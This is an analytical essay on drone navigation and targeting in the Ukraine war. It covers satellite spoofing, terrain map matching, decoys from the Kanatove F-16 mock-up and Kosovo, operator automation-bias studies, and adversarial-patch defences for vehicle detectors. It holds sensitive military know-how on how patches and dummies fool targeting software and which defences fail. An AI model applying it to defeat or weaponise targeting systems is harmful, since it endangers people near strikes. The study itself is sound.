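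Ukraine's foreign ministry told Reuters, for *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026), that it had intelligence about Russia deliberately sending drones towards the Baltic states, and Lithuania's foreign minister has also said the diversions are deliberate. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland* reports that transmitters in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, send false coordinates, but its source is a Finnish broadcaster's account of an investigation by The Telegraph. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters instead that Ukraine flew its drones close to the Baltic border on purpose, because Russia would hesitate to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this.

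These accounts are partly compatible. If a drone's route runs along a border, a small drift will carry it across, whether the cause is noise, wind or a false signal. But noise can't steer a drone to a chosen destination, so the accusation that Russia aimed the drones at its neighbours depends on either spoofing or jammers placed where drift would carry the drones across the border. Publishing the position logs from a recovered drone might settle the matter. Three of the Finnish drones came down without exploding, but none of the official statements mentions a log.

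Drones were still straying in November, when Latvia's army said that one in its airspace had been a Russian Geran (Russia's name for the Shahed) and that another was most likely Ukrainian, according to Antena 3's *Letonia anunţă că o dronă care a pătruns în spaţiul său aerian*.

### Matching the ground to a stored map

A drone can avoid false satellite signals by navigating without satellites. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its medium-range drones scan roads, rivers and the shape of the landscape with a camera and compare them with satellite pictures loaded before launch. Irina Terekh of Fire Point told UNN that her company uses this kind of comparison for the final correction before a strike. This method gives a spoofer no signal to imitate, and each successful match removes the error that inertial sensors have built up since the previous match.

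The software usually searches the stored pictures for the one most like the camera image, which gives a rough position, and then aligns the two images in detail. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) tested the second stage by leaving it out and taking the location of the most similar picture as the answer. The system then did poorly on both the share of successful fixes and the average error. Accuracy also dropped noticeably without the part of the system that compares recognisable kinds of features and their arrangement. Overall resemblance is therefore a weak guide to position, as one would expect in country where many crossroads between fields look alike.

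The ground also changes after the satellite has photographed it. Snow covers fields, farmers harvest crops and trees lose their leaves. Shelling does more damage, because it destroys the buildings and bridges that make good landmarks. Researchers have responded by matching features that change less than colour. *SWA-PF* (2025) matches kinds of terrain and builds on earlier work on recognising places across seasons. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) uses geometric maps of cities, which don't change with the seasons but go out of date when buildings collapse. For night flights, *Structure-Aware Matching for Robust UAV Thermal-to-Satellite Geo-Localization* (2026) compares thermal images with ordinary satellite pictures, although a warm road or a cold field may look quite different in the two.

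*SASGeo* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of a changed battlefield, since it gives more weight to the map features that are least likely to change. Its test was a proof of concept on synthetic data, which can show that the method works for the kinds of changes simulated, but shelling may alter the ground in other ways. No published trial appears to have tested map matching over real ground that an enemy has tried to alter.

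Smoke and low cloud affect map matching much as jamming affects a satellite receiver, because they remove the signal without substituting a false one. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in ten minutes. At Katkov's rate of drift, it would be about 1.5 kilometres off course if it could not see the ground for that time, which is more than the radius of the permitted circle in the example. Once the ground came back into view, it could correct its position if the camera found a match before the software allowed an attack.

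For a weapon that navigates by matching the ground to stored pictures, the equivalent of spoofing is altering landmarks, which is much harder. An army can paint aircraft on a runway, as Russia has, but to make one place match the stored picture of another it would have to change roads, woods and buildings consistently over several square kilometres. Covering or destroying a few landmarks could still prevent a match or make a wrong one more likely. For example, if a bridge has collapsed, a drone that follows the river to find it might mistake the next intact bridge for it.

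False satellite signals can also disrupt map matching by shifting the search window. To save computing time and avoid lookalikes, software may search only the stored pictures near its estimated position. If that estimate comes from a satellite receiver and a spoofer has moved it by 3 kilometres, a window with a radius of 2 kilometres will not include the true location, so the software will find either no match or a wrong one. A radius of 5 kilometres would include the true location, but the window would cover more than six times the area and contain more places that look alike. Designers can prevent spoofing from moving the window by basing it only on inertial sensors and earlier camera matches, though errors will still build up whenever the camera can't see the ground.

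If a drone uses the same camera to navigate and to recognise its target, haze that blurs a crossroads also blurs the vehicles on it. The software is therefore most likely to misjudge its position when it is also least reliable at recognising targets.

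## Would a person on the link have caught the deception?

A working link doesn't guarantee that the operator will notice a trick, because haze that blurs a crossroads for the software also blurs it for a person watching the same video. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which drone operators had to tell decoys from real targets. The available evidence, from war reports and experiments on related tasks, is mixed.

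### The mock-up at Kanatove

On 26 January 2026 a Russian BM-35 drone hit a full-size mock-up of an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, about 180 kilometres behind the front. According to UNITED24 Media, the drone had a Starlink connection that let its crew fly it live, so the crew appears to have fallen for the decoy despite having a working link.

Rubicon, the Russian drone unit responsible, gave a different account when it published the video, announcing that it had destroyed a mock-up on which Ukrainian technicians trained, according to NEWS.ru's *Точный удар «Рубикона» по F-16 на Украине попал на видео*. Soha's Vietnamese article *Drone tấn công mô hình F* (2026) relays a fuller version from Russian officials, in which reconnaissance found the mock-up and commanders ordered the strike after confirming the target. If that is true, the crew wasn't fooled and Russia knowingly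 used a long-range drone on a dummy.

A unit that discovered its mistake only after the strike might tell the same story. Some Russians at first cheered what they took to be the loss of a real F-16, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16*, and the footage circulated only about three days after the strike, which left time to re-examine it. Rubicon may also have been wrong about what it hit. SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) quotes an analyst who identified the aircraft as a plywood decoy made by Apate, a Ukrainian volunteer group. Others thought it might be one of the unflyable American airframes that Ukraine uses for training.

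The dummy's air intake was angular, where a real F-16's is rounded, and its wings drooped. Both faults were visible in the drone's video, but the crew had only the last part of the approach to notice them, while an analyst can freeze the frame and compare it with photographs. The drone was also a one-way weapon, so an operator who doubts the target at that point loses the drone by turning away and may reasonably decide to strike anyway. The strike therefore shows that a working link didn't prevent an attack on a dummy, but it is weak evidence that the dummy deceived anyone.

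### What NATO's pilots hit in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslavia in the 1999 Kosovo war, pilots found and identified most tanks themselves, without recognition software and usually from a great height. Yugoslav troops put out dummy tanks to deceive them. That July, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that many of the tanks NATO had supposedly damaged were made of wood and plastic sheeting, and that some had pans of water inside, which warmed in the sun and gave off heat similar to a tank's.

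NATO's count of Yugoslav tank losses fell as people looked more closely. At the end of the war, officials claimed 150 of an estimated 400. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the figure at around 120, according to Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report*. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, soon reduced it to 110. In September, after investigators had spent weeks on the ground, he reduced it to 93, including self-propelled guns. One Yugoslav general claimed that his army had lost seven tanks, according to The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*.

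The dispute resumed in May 2000, when Newsweek published figures from an American air force document that counted 14 tanks as verifiably destroyed. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) reported that, across all kinds of target, the document contained evidence of only 58 of the 744 strikes NATO had called confirmed. Defenders of the air force replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* that the document was a working draft of one part of the study, and that nobody had suppressed it.

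The two sides agreed on more than the headlines suggested. According to a British minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the UK Parliament, physical evidence remained on the ground for 26 of the 93 vehicles in NATO's count. Of those 26, 14 were tanks, the same number Newsweek reported. The dispute was over the other 67, for which NATO relied on other sources. NATO explained that armies tow away damaged vehicles to repair them or strip them for parts, which is true. A critic replied in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the investigators had first made a case for only 77, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 repeat hits as separate kills. This weakens the figure of 93 but doesn't address towing.

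NATO's breakdown of its pilots' 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, published in The Independent, gives some idea of how often dummies worked.

| What the investigators concluded | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle, confirmed on site | 26 |
| Hit, confirmed by several other sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Excluding duplicates, pilots reported hitting 162 objects. If the nine known decoys were the only ones hit, decoys drew about 6 per cent of these strikes. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share was 43 per cent. The true share is probably between the two, since some of the 60 must have been misses or hits on vehicles that the Yugoslavs had removed. So pilots with years of training, looking with their own eyes, were wrong at least some of the time, and several weeks of searching couldn't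 establish how often.

In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019), one of those pilots, describes flying A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo, mostly above 3,000 metres. In 2010 he returned to six places he had attacked and compared his mission reports with what villagers remembered. The reports matched the villagers' memories wherever he had seen the target.

The exception was a long metal barn. Intelligence had reported tanks near that village, and the evening before, he had discussed another large building, where a Predator surveillance drone had shown Serbian forces moving 20 vehicles inside. He saw tracks in the mud leading to the barn from freshly dug earth banks like those that sheltered Serbian tanks. He inferred that there was armour inside and attacked, but the villagers' accounts didn't support his inference.

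Perhaps nobody set out to deceive him, but the mistake shows how someone could. The decoy maker's essay in War on the Rocks cites Magruder's principle, an old rule of military deception that it is easier to reinforce what an enemy already believes than to create a new belief. A person on the link knows what happened at another barn the day before, information a classifier lacks. Such knowledge can make an operator suspicious of a lone tank, but it can also make mud tracks look like proof.

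On another mission, a radar aircraft reported a convoy of 50 vehicles. Haun flew over to look and saw a column of refugees, and what he saw prevented a disaster. The radar had correctly detected vehicles, but it couldn't show who was in them.

He warns that unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas where the Serbs had put many of their decoys, so the sites he could visit were probably those where pilots had the easiest job.

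### A striped truck on a thermal screen

Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that a person easily sees through the paint on Russian trucks. Defense Express argued that the paint would do little good because thermal cameras don't register paint patterns. It wrote that an operator using one "may not even notice it", according to SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks*. The two comments are consistent, because an operator who sees a warm truck without its stripes has still identified it correctly.

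Both expect a person who looks at the truck to recognise it, and they are probably right. Analysts cited by Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian site retelling a Telegraph report, doubted the paint for much the same reason, since human operators still help decide what to strike.

None of them discussed whether the operator would look. If the paint works, the software misses the truck and draws no box around it on the screen. An operator who searches the video unaided can still find it, but one who oversees several Hornets and waits for the software to flag something may never pay attention to that part of the picture. Psychologists call it an error of omission when people fail to act because a machine raised no alarm. The link gives some protection against false strikes even when the operator only reviews matches, but almost none against missed targets unless the operator also searches the video.

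### Experiments with machine advice

Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it when it should be followed. Little of this research concerns military identification. The largest experiment that does, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries.

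Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shapes of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten pictures in which these features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, after they answered, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave an opinion, and they could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the adviser's opinion was right or wrong.

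Participants changed their answers after AI advice 23 per cent of the time, and about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got no practice answers right changed their minds more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had got all five right. But the average practice score was only 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing whether each target was "ours" or "theirs", so most participants had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice.

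In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 per cent right in practice compared with 52 per cent of the civilians. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which an attentive person could check the answer by eye. When the AI was wrong, an estimated 8 per cent of the cadets' decisions followed it, compared with 18 per cent of the civilians'.

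The two groups passed up correct advice at similar rates, in 44 and 45 per cent of trials. These figures probably include many people who were already right, so they are weak evidence of widespread distrust of the AI. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have received it about 524 times. The paper counts 516 trials, which is too many for it to have excluded the rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. For the same reason, the share of people who gave up a correct answer on the AI's advice is probably higher than the reported 8 and 18 per cent.

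These results are more encouraging than Andrew Hoskins's claim that operators are almost always under pressure to defer, but they may not apply directly to drones. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which gave them a reason to stick with it, whereas a Hornet operator sees the software's label before forming a judgement. The wrong advice in the experiments was also random, while a deceiver would choose cases in which both the software and the operator were likely to be mistaken. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets may be a favourable sample, since their training is probably not representative of the average American soldier's.

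The cadets' one visible weakness, a reasonable one, was that they deferred more to advisers described as extensively tested. They changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of those advisers' opinions, compared with 4.6 per cent of opinions from advisers still in testing. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator will come to trust a recogniser that has been right for months on ordinary roads, and will still trust it when the enemy first puts out a new decoy.

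Over-reliance on automation has killed people in combat. According to Horowitz and Kahn, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people in 2003. Faults in automated tracking and identification were partly to blame, and the operators' established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* says that researchers have implicated automation bias in these accidents. It also warns against counting on experience as a safeguard, because one study found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than novices.

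People can also overrule a system that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

### What a second look is worth

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a person could add. Suppose the weapons' software examines 100 objects, 30 real targets and 70 decoys. It accepts 90 per cent of the real targets and 60 per cent of the decoys, so without a person the weapons strike 27 real targets and 42 decoys, and only 39 per cent of the strikes are on real targets. The table shows what happens if a person reviews those 69 matches in different ways.

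| What the person does | Real targets struck | Decoys struck | Share of strikes on real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| Rejects 10% of the real ones and half the decoys | 24.3 | 21 | 54% |
| Rejects 10% of both | 24.3 | 37.8 | 39% |
| Rejects half of both | 13.5 | 21 | 39% |

The person in the second row is useful, because the army avoids 21 strikes on decoys and loses about three hits on real targets. The person in the last row avoids just as many strikes on decoys, but rejects real targets as often as decoys, so striking half the matches at random would have achieved the same result.

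What matters is how differently the person treats real targets and decoys. The ratio of real targets to decoys among the strikes changes by the ratio of the two approval rates:

$$\frac{\text{real}}{\text{decoys}}=\frac{27}{42}\times\frac{0.9}{0.5}\approx 1.16$$

If the approval rates are equal, the fraction on the right is 1 and the review changes nothing except the number of strikes.

An operator's record in training can be misleading. Suppose that an operator working without the software rejects 35 of the 70 decoys in a test. That seems to match the person in the second row. In combat, however, this operator never sees the 28 decoys that the software has already rejected, so the result depends on how many of those the operator would also have caught.

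| Decoys that both would reject | Decoys the operator stops after the software | Decoys struck | Share of strikes on real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 7 | 35 | 41% |
| 14 | 21 | 21 | 54% |
| 0 | 35 | 7 | 78% |

The operator is equally skilled in every row and rejects 10 per cent of the real targets. In the first row, the software and the operator detect the same flaws, such as a missing gun barrel, and the operator's check raises the share by only two points. The middle row shows the result if the two are independent, with the operator rejecting half of the decoys the software accepted, the same proportion as in the test. In the last row, the operator and the software catch entirely different decoys. An army that wants to know whether its operators are an independent check therefore has to test them on decoys that have already fooled its software.

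Over-reliance reduces the benefit further. If the person in the second row of the first table approves one match in five without really judging it, the share of strikes on real targets falls from 54 to 50 per cent, a smaller loss than the one from shared blind spots. One in five is close to the rate at which civilians followed wrong AI advice. It is unclear which of these problems drone units have, because no army has published rejection rates for either decoys or real targets.

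### When the link is a real check

An operator's judgement is worth most when, like Stanislav Petrov's in 1983, it draws on information that the software doesn't have. An operator who looks only at the weapon's own video has less to add, and on a thermal camera may be deceived by the same pan of warm water. (A second sensor on the weapon could supply some of the missing information, at a price.)

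It probably also matters whether operators judge a target before or after they see the machine's label. In the aircraft experiments, people judged first and were then given the machine's answer. A drone's screen could do the same by showing a possible target without a label until the operator had decided what it was. Nobody seems to have tested this with drone crews, and it would take seconds that they may not have. Armies could at least measure how well their crews spot decoys, by slipping recordings of dummies into an operator's training feed and counting how many the operator rejects. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, a 2023 article in War on the Rocks, proposed monitoring the operators' performance as well as the AI's.

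More time helps only if the operator uses it to identify the target. *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds to look his target in the eye* (Bellini, 2026) describes a Russian pilot who had 15 seconds of live video before he struck a young civilian. That is longer than a Hornet operator usually has between lock and impact. Russian military channels celebrated the footage as the elimination of enemy forces until independent monitors recognised what it showed. We can't tell from the footage whether the pilot mistook the civilian for a soldier or didn't care.

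The link must also still be working when a decoy's flaws become visible. Decoys are most convincing from far away, and the weapon may need to be close before its operator can notice a badly shaped air intake. Soldiers often lose the signal at that point. A link that works for 95 per cent of a flight may fail during the only seconds in which a person could have spotted the decoy.

### Checks that need no link

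Some of what an operator does in the last seconds can happen before launch. A person can study the object through a reconnaissance drone for several minutes, from more than one side, and compare it with earlier pictures, which gives a better look than the view from a dive. In Kosovo, operators using a Predator's link spotted a military convoy, and Haun then attacked it with a missile that didn't need a link. The villagers' accounts confirmed that strike. The Predator flew lower and slower than any manned aircraft and could stay longer, so it could identify vehicles that other sensors couldn't.

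This confirmation goes out of date quickly. A Yugoslav official told The Independent that missile crews fired, then replaced their batteries with mock-ups, and that NATO's analysts took so long to find the launch site that the aircraft came back and bombed the dummies. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 2 kilometres in 40 seconds, which leaves a crew hardly any time for such a swap. A 180-kilometre flight takes an hour, and a lorry that was at the target site at launch could be 60 kilometres away when the drone arrives.

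Commanders can also check the area instead of the object. In the example with 100 objects, suppose reconnaissance lets a commander choose a different place, where 60 of the 100 are real. The same software, with nobody watching, then strikes 54 real targets and 24 decoys. Real targets make up 69 per cent of the strikes, a higher share than the careful operator achieved in the place full of dummies. This works only while the reconnaissance is right, and people studying pictures taken from far away made many of the mistakes in Kosovo.

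Confirming the target before launch can replace much of what the link provided if the weapon locks onto the object that the person examined. A weapon that selects its own target may instead choose a dummy that soldiers put out after launch, or a bus that has just driven into the area.

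## Defences inside the weapon and how fast they age

Once a weapon is out of contact, only its own software and sensors can detect a trick. Researchers have proposed many defences for image recognisers but tested nearly all of them on people, cars and road signs, not military vehicles. Most of this work concerns patterns that hide an object, so it is better evidence about missed targets than about false strikes. Defences that look for such patterns would not detect a good dummy tank, because it has none.

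An enemy may also know how the defence works, perhaps from examining a wrecked weapon. It might then design a pattern to beat both the detector and the defence, which researchers call an adaptive attack. A defence that stops patterns designed for an unprotected detector may fail against such an attack.

### Training on deceptive examples

Developers can paste misleading patterns into the training pictures and keep the correct labels, so that the detector learns to recognise a car even with a strange sheet on its roof. This adds no computing in flight.

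Training a detector on pictures that contain adversarial patches tends to give narrow protection. According to *IPG* (2025), patches usually appear in particular places and shapes, so the detector may resist only the patches it saw in training. If too many of the objects in the training pictures carry a patch, the detector can learn that the patch is part of the object and report objects that aren't there. A weapon trained that way would miss fewer targets but make more false strikes.

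Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tuned a patch to hide people from a detector, retrained the detector on it, then tuned a new patch against the retrained detector, continuing for five rounds. When each retraining used only the newest patch, later patches still beat the detector. Retraining on three new patches per round made the detector better at resisting the latest ones, but it lost some of its resistance to those from the previous round. It kept its resistance only when the training images included every earlier patch.

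Patches from later rounds also worked better on other detectors than first-round patches did, so hardening the detector had helped to produce stronger attacks. Bayer and colleagues concluded that this kind of training is not enough alone. The detector's forgetting of earlier patches may matter most to an army, because an enemy could reuse an older paint pattern.

### ARMOR

A detector can also learn from patches that nobody has tuned. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, started from a detector that already recognised cars from above and trained it further on 780 pictures of the street used in the 2021 patch tests by Du and colleagues. The extra training had three stages:

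1. The detector trains on the ordinary pictures.
2. It trains on pictures in which everything except the cars is black and each car carries a patch of random pixels. This discourages it from relying on the background, and teaches it that a car with a patch is still a car.
3. It trains on a mixture of blacked-out and complete pictures.

The last stage corrects a fault that the second introduces. After two stages the detector had learned to report cars where there was only ordinary background, and its precision on pictures without patches was only 0.64 out of 1. The mixture used in the last stage restored it to 1.

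The researchers then printed a patch and stuck it to the roof of a car. The table shows the detector's average confidence that a car was present. Detectors commonly report an object only if this confidence is above 0.5.

| Test | No defence | Ordinary extra training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cars, no patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Real cars, printed patch on the roof | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
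| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Digital patch tuned against the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

Ordinary extra training accounts for about half of the improvement from 0.01 to 0.75. The average score of 0.75 had a standard deviation of 0.23, so the detector probably still missed the car in some frames.

Wang and colleagues tested motion blur on three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors, because driving real cars fast in a small area would have been dangerous. When the cars had no patch, ARMOR's average score was only 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the undefended detector. They suspect that their training makes the detector depend on the features of the car itself, which blur changes. On these averages, a weapon that attacked only above 0.7 would ignore a blurred car with no patch. Blur from a diving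 drone affects the whole picture and may have a different effect, which nobody seems to have measured for ARMOR.

The attacker who made the printed patch had the undefended detector and the training pictures but didn't know about the defence. In digital tests, an attacker with knowledge of ARMOR lowered its score to 0.62, and the most damaging of several variants lowered it to 0.48, just under the usual threshold. The other defences' scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. Nobody printed the stronger patches, so ARMOR's physical results cover only an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

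### Finding the patch and covering it

Another approach is to find the patch in each picture and cover it before the detector runs. The software may look for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, or it may be trained to recognise patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 pictures, with patches made in 13 ways and tuned against 11 detectors. Without a defence, the detectors' average score for accuracy in finding people was 31 per cent.

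Speed matters on a weapon, so the table gives the time each of four defences took to process one picture and how far a Hornet diving at 200 kilometres an hour would travel in that time. A drone's small computer would probably be slower than the researchers' equipment.

| Defence | Average score | Time per picture | Distance covered | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61% | 0.04 seconds | 2 metres | Easily beats it |
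| NutNet | 77% | 0.07 seconds | 4 metres | Has more success than against DIFFender |
| DIFFender | 56% | 12 seconds | 680 metres | Has more difficulty |
| PAD | 76% | About 30 seconds | 1,700 metres | Has little effect |

From the Hornet's usual lock-on range of 300 to 500 metres, the two slower defences, PAD and DIFFender, would still be processing their first image when the drone hit. They resist attack for reasons related to their slowness. PAD uses a large, complex model that is hard for an attacker to optimise against, and DIFFender uses a process that includes randomness. Zmask and Jedi also held up, because a patch without the properties they detect is less effective, but their average scores were only 57 and 59 per cent.

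Patches that resemble ordinary pictures were harder to find, and SAC did almost nothing against two such types. However, these patches also did less damage. Detectors without a defence still scored above 70 per cent against them, compared with 34 to 44 per cent against three more conspicuous types. An enemy who makes a patch look natural therefore gives up some of its effect.

Covering suspected patches can backfire. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches, which caused detection errors. In Wang and colleagues' tests on street pictures, a version of PAD located only one of two car-roof patches, perhaps because the smooth pattern looked normal.

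Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, vary the detector rather than remove the patch. For every frame, their software uses random numbers to generate several slightly different versions of the detector and alters the picture differently for each, so a pattern that fools one version is less likely to fool them all. They assume that a strong attacker knows everything except the random numbers, which is a good assumption for a weapon whose wreckage an enemy can recover and study.

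The method also makes it safer to lower the threshold for attacking. Hidden objects and spurious detections both tend to get low scores, and Wu and colleagues tell them apart by how much the versions disagree.

Running ten versions cut the speed from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer from the same family as the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone. A diving Hornet would cover 10 metres between frames but still get about 30 to 50 frames between lock-on range and impact, which might be enough. Another mode needs less computing because it runs one detector and adds the others only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes, so it is little use if the pattern has hidden the truck from the start.

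Looking for sudden changes between frames isn't a reliable safeguard either. Xie and colleagues designed the pattern on their umbrella to have a consistent effect over time, and reported that it got past defences that check for inconsistency.

### Guarantees for patches of limited size

Certified defences rely on a proof rather than test results. A common method places blank masks over the picture so that any patch up to a chosen size is fully covered by at least one mask. The software reclassifies the picture with each mask applied, and then with pairs of masks.

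Suppose the software answers "truck" for a clean picture under every pair of masks, and an enemy then adds a patch. One mask hides the patch completely. With that mask in place, the software is classifying a masked version of the clean picture, so it answers "truck" whatever second mask it adds. If it starts with a mask that leaves the patch visible, it may give a wrong answer, but one of the second masks will hide the patch and bring back "truck". The software accepts the answer that stays the same under every second mask, so it accepts "truck".

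The proof holds however the patch is designed, even if the enemy knows the method. It requires a classifier that copes with masked pictures, and many don't. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that training for this raised the share of pictures with a guarantee from 1.7 to 53.5 per cent for one classifier and from 4.8 to 60.0 per cent for another, against a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the picture. Each picture took 666 passes through the classifier, one for each of 36 masks and one for each pair of masks.

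Guarantees shrink quickly as patches grow. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, tested their method on everyday pictures 224 pixels wide. It gave a correct, guaranteed answer for 57.8 per cent of them against patches 16 pixels wide, but for only 39.5 per cent against patches 32 pixels wide, which cover 2 per cent of the picture. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that two older methods could guarantee nothing useful once patches reached 96 pixels. Designers must also fix the maximum patch size in advance, and *CertMask* (2025) leaves patches of unknown size to future work. Stripes that cover a whole truck far exceed all these limits.

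Those percentages are for clean pictures, but a weapon would often need the guarantee when the patch is already in view, and earlier mask-based methods can't provide one then. The method of Zhou and colleagues gave a correct answer with a guarantee on 35.1 per cent of pictures that a 16-pixel patch had successfully attacked. It took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify a standard set of 50,000 pictures, or about 2.4 seconds each. A diving Hornet would cover 136 metres in that time.

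These results are for classifiers that label a whole picture. Detectors, which also have to find the object, are harder to protect. Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, and it scored 69 per cent against one patch and against two. NutNet, which offers no guarantee, scored 87 per cent against one patch and 84 per cent against two. ObjectSeeker's computing needs also grow exponentially with the number of patches.

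None of these defences helps against a dummy. If the software mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one, a guarantee against patch attacks means only that no small patch on the inflatable could change that answer.

### Refusing to strike

A weapon could also decline to attack when something looks wrong. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that is guaranteed to detect any harmful patch up to a chosen size in the images the guarantee covers, though not to label those images correctly. A weapon with a link could send the warning to a person, but for one without a link, the designers have to decide beforehand whether it should fly on, search elsewhere or destroy itself.

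Designers could extend the rule from patches to anything unlike the training pictures. The classifier's confidence is a poor measure of how unfamiliar an image is, so the weapon would need a separate one. No army or manufacturer appears to have published a test of such a rule on a weapon.

*MRCert*'s classifier got 81.3 per cent of clean pictures right, but had a guarantee for only 57.8 per cent. A weapon that acted only on guaranteed answers would refuse 29 of every 100 pictures it had classified correctly, even with no enemy interfering. If the guarantee had to cover patches twice as wide, the weapon would refuse about half. A rule that rejected unfamiliar pictures might refuse fewer, but it too would reject some real targets because of unusual light, damage or cargo.

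A rule against attacking unfamiliar-looking objects protects people near a crude dummy, but it also protects a real truck if painted stripes make the truck look unfamiliar. An enemy that knew the rule could paint its real trucks strangely and leave its dummies ordinary green, so that the weapon attacked the dummies instead.

### Two sensors and one heated replica

Requiring two sensors to agree is the onboard defence most relevant to decoys, because many decoys copy only one kind of signature. How much it helps depends on whether the same decoys fool both sensors.

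Suppose a type of decoy fools the camera software 60 per cent of the time and the thermal software 40 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, it fools both 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent of the time. But if one heated replica can fool both, every decoy that fools the thermal software may also fool the camera software, in which case the figure rises to 40 per cent, the same as for the thermal software alone.

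The table also includes real tanks, on the assumption that the camera software recognises 90 per cent of them, the thermal software recognises 80 per cent, and their misses are independent. All the numbers are invented.

| Weapon attacks if | Decoys struck, independent failures | Decoys struck, one replica fools both | Real tanks struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera software finds a match | 60 | 60 | 90 |
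| Thermal software finds a match | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Both find a match | 24 | 40 | 72 |
| Either finds a match | 76 | 60 | 98 |

Against good heated replicas, a weapon that requires its thermal imager and a second sensor to agree strikes as many decoys as one with only the thermal imager, and fewer real tanks. Hiding a tank is also easier, because the enemy needs to defeat only one of the two sensors.

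The decoy maker can strongly influence how far the sensors' failures overlap. Once an army learns that the enemy's drones carry thermal imagers, it has a reason to pay for heated decoys, and the 24 per cent in a developer's tests may rise to something closer to 40 per cent in the field. Adding a third sensor, such as radar, raises the cost of a convincing decoy but doesn't remove the problem. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) cites physical attacks on recognisers that use infrared, several bands of light at once, and radar images.

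Nobody seems to have published how often real decoys fool a camera and a thermal imager at the same time. That figure would be more useful than the separate rate for each sensor, and an army could measure it in an afternoon with a few inflatable decoys and some heating pads.

Requiring sensors to agree also fails as a defence when one of them provides no useful data. An ordinary camera is of little use at night, so the weapon must either stop attacking after dark or rely on the thermal imager alone.

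### The retraining race

Humphreys' prediction that any one paint scheme would soon stop working depends on developers being able to keep up. After a new paint scheme appears, someone has to notice it, collect and label pictures, retrain the software, check that it hasn't become worse at anything else, and load it onto drones. Drones already at the front keep the old version until someone updates them, and truck crews can repaint in the meantime.

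Suppose the whole process of updating the drones' software takes three weeks and the crews change their paint every 30 days. The software is out of date for 21 days in every 30, or 70 per cent of the time. Cutting the process to one week reduces this to 23 per cent. If the crews repaint faster than developers can retrain the software, it is always out of date.

The one recorded change, from stripes to swirls, may not have been part of such a race. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a notice from Humphreys' group, dates the stripes to June. RFE/RL reported the swirls only days after pictures of the stripes emerged, which was probably too little time for Ukrainian developers to retrain their software and Russian crews to notice.

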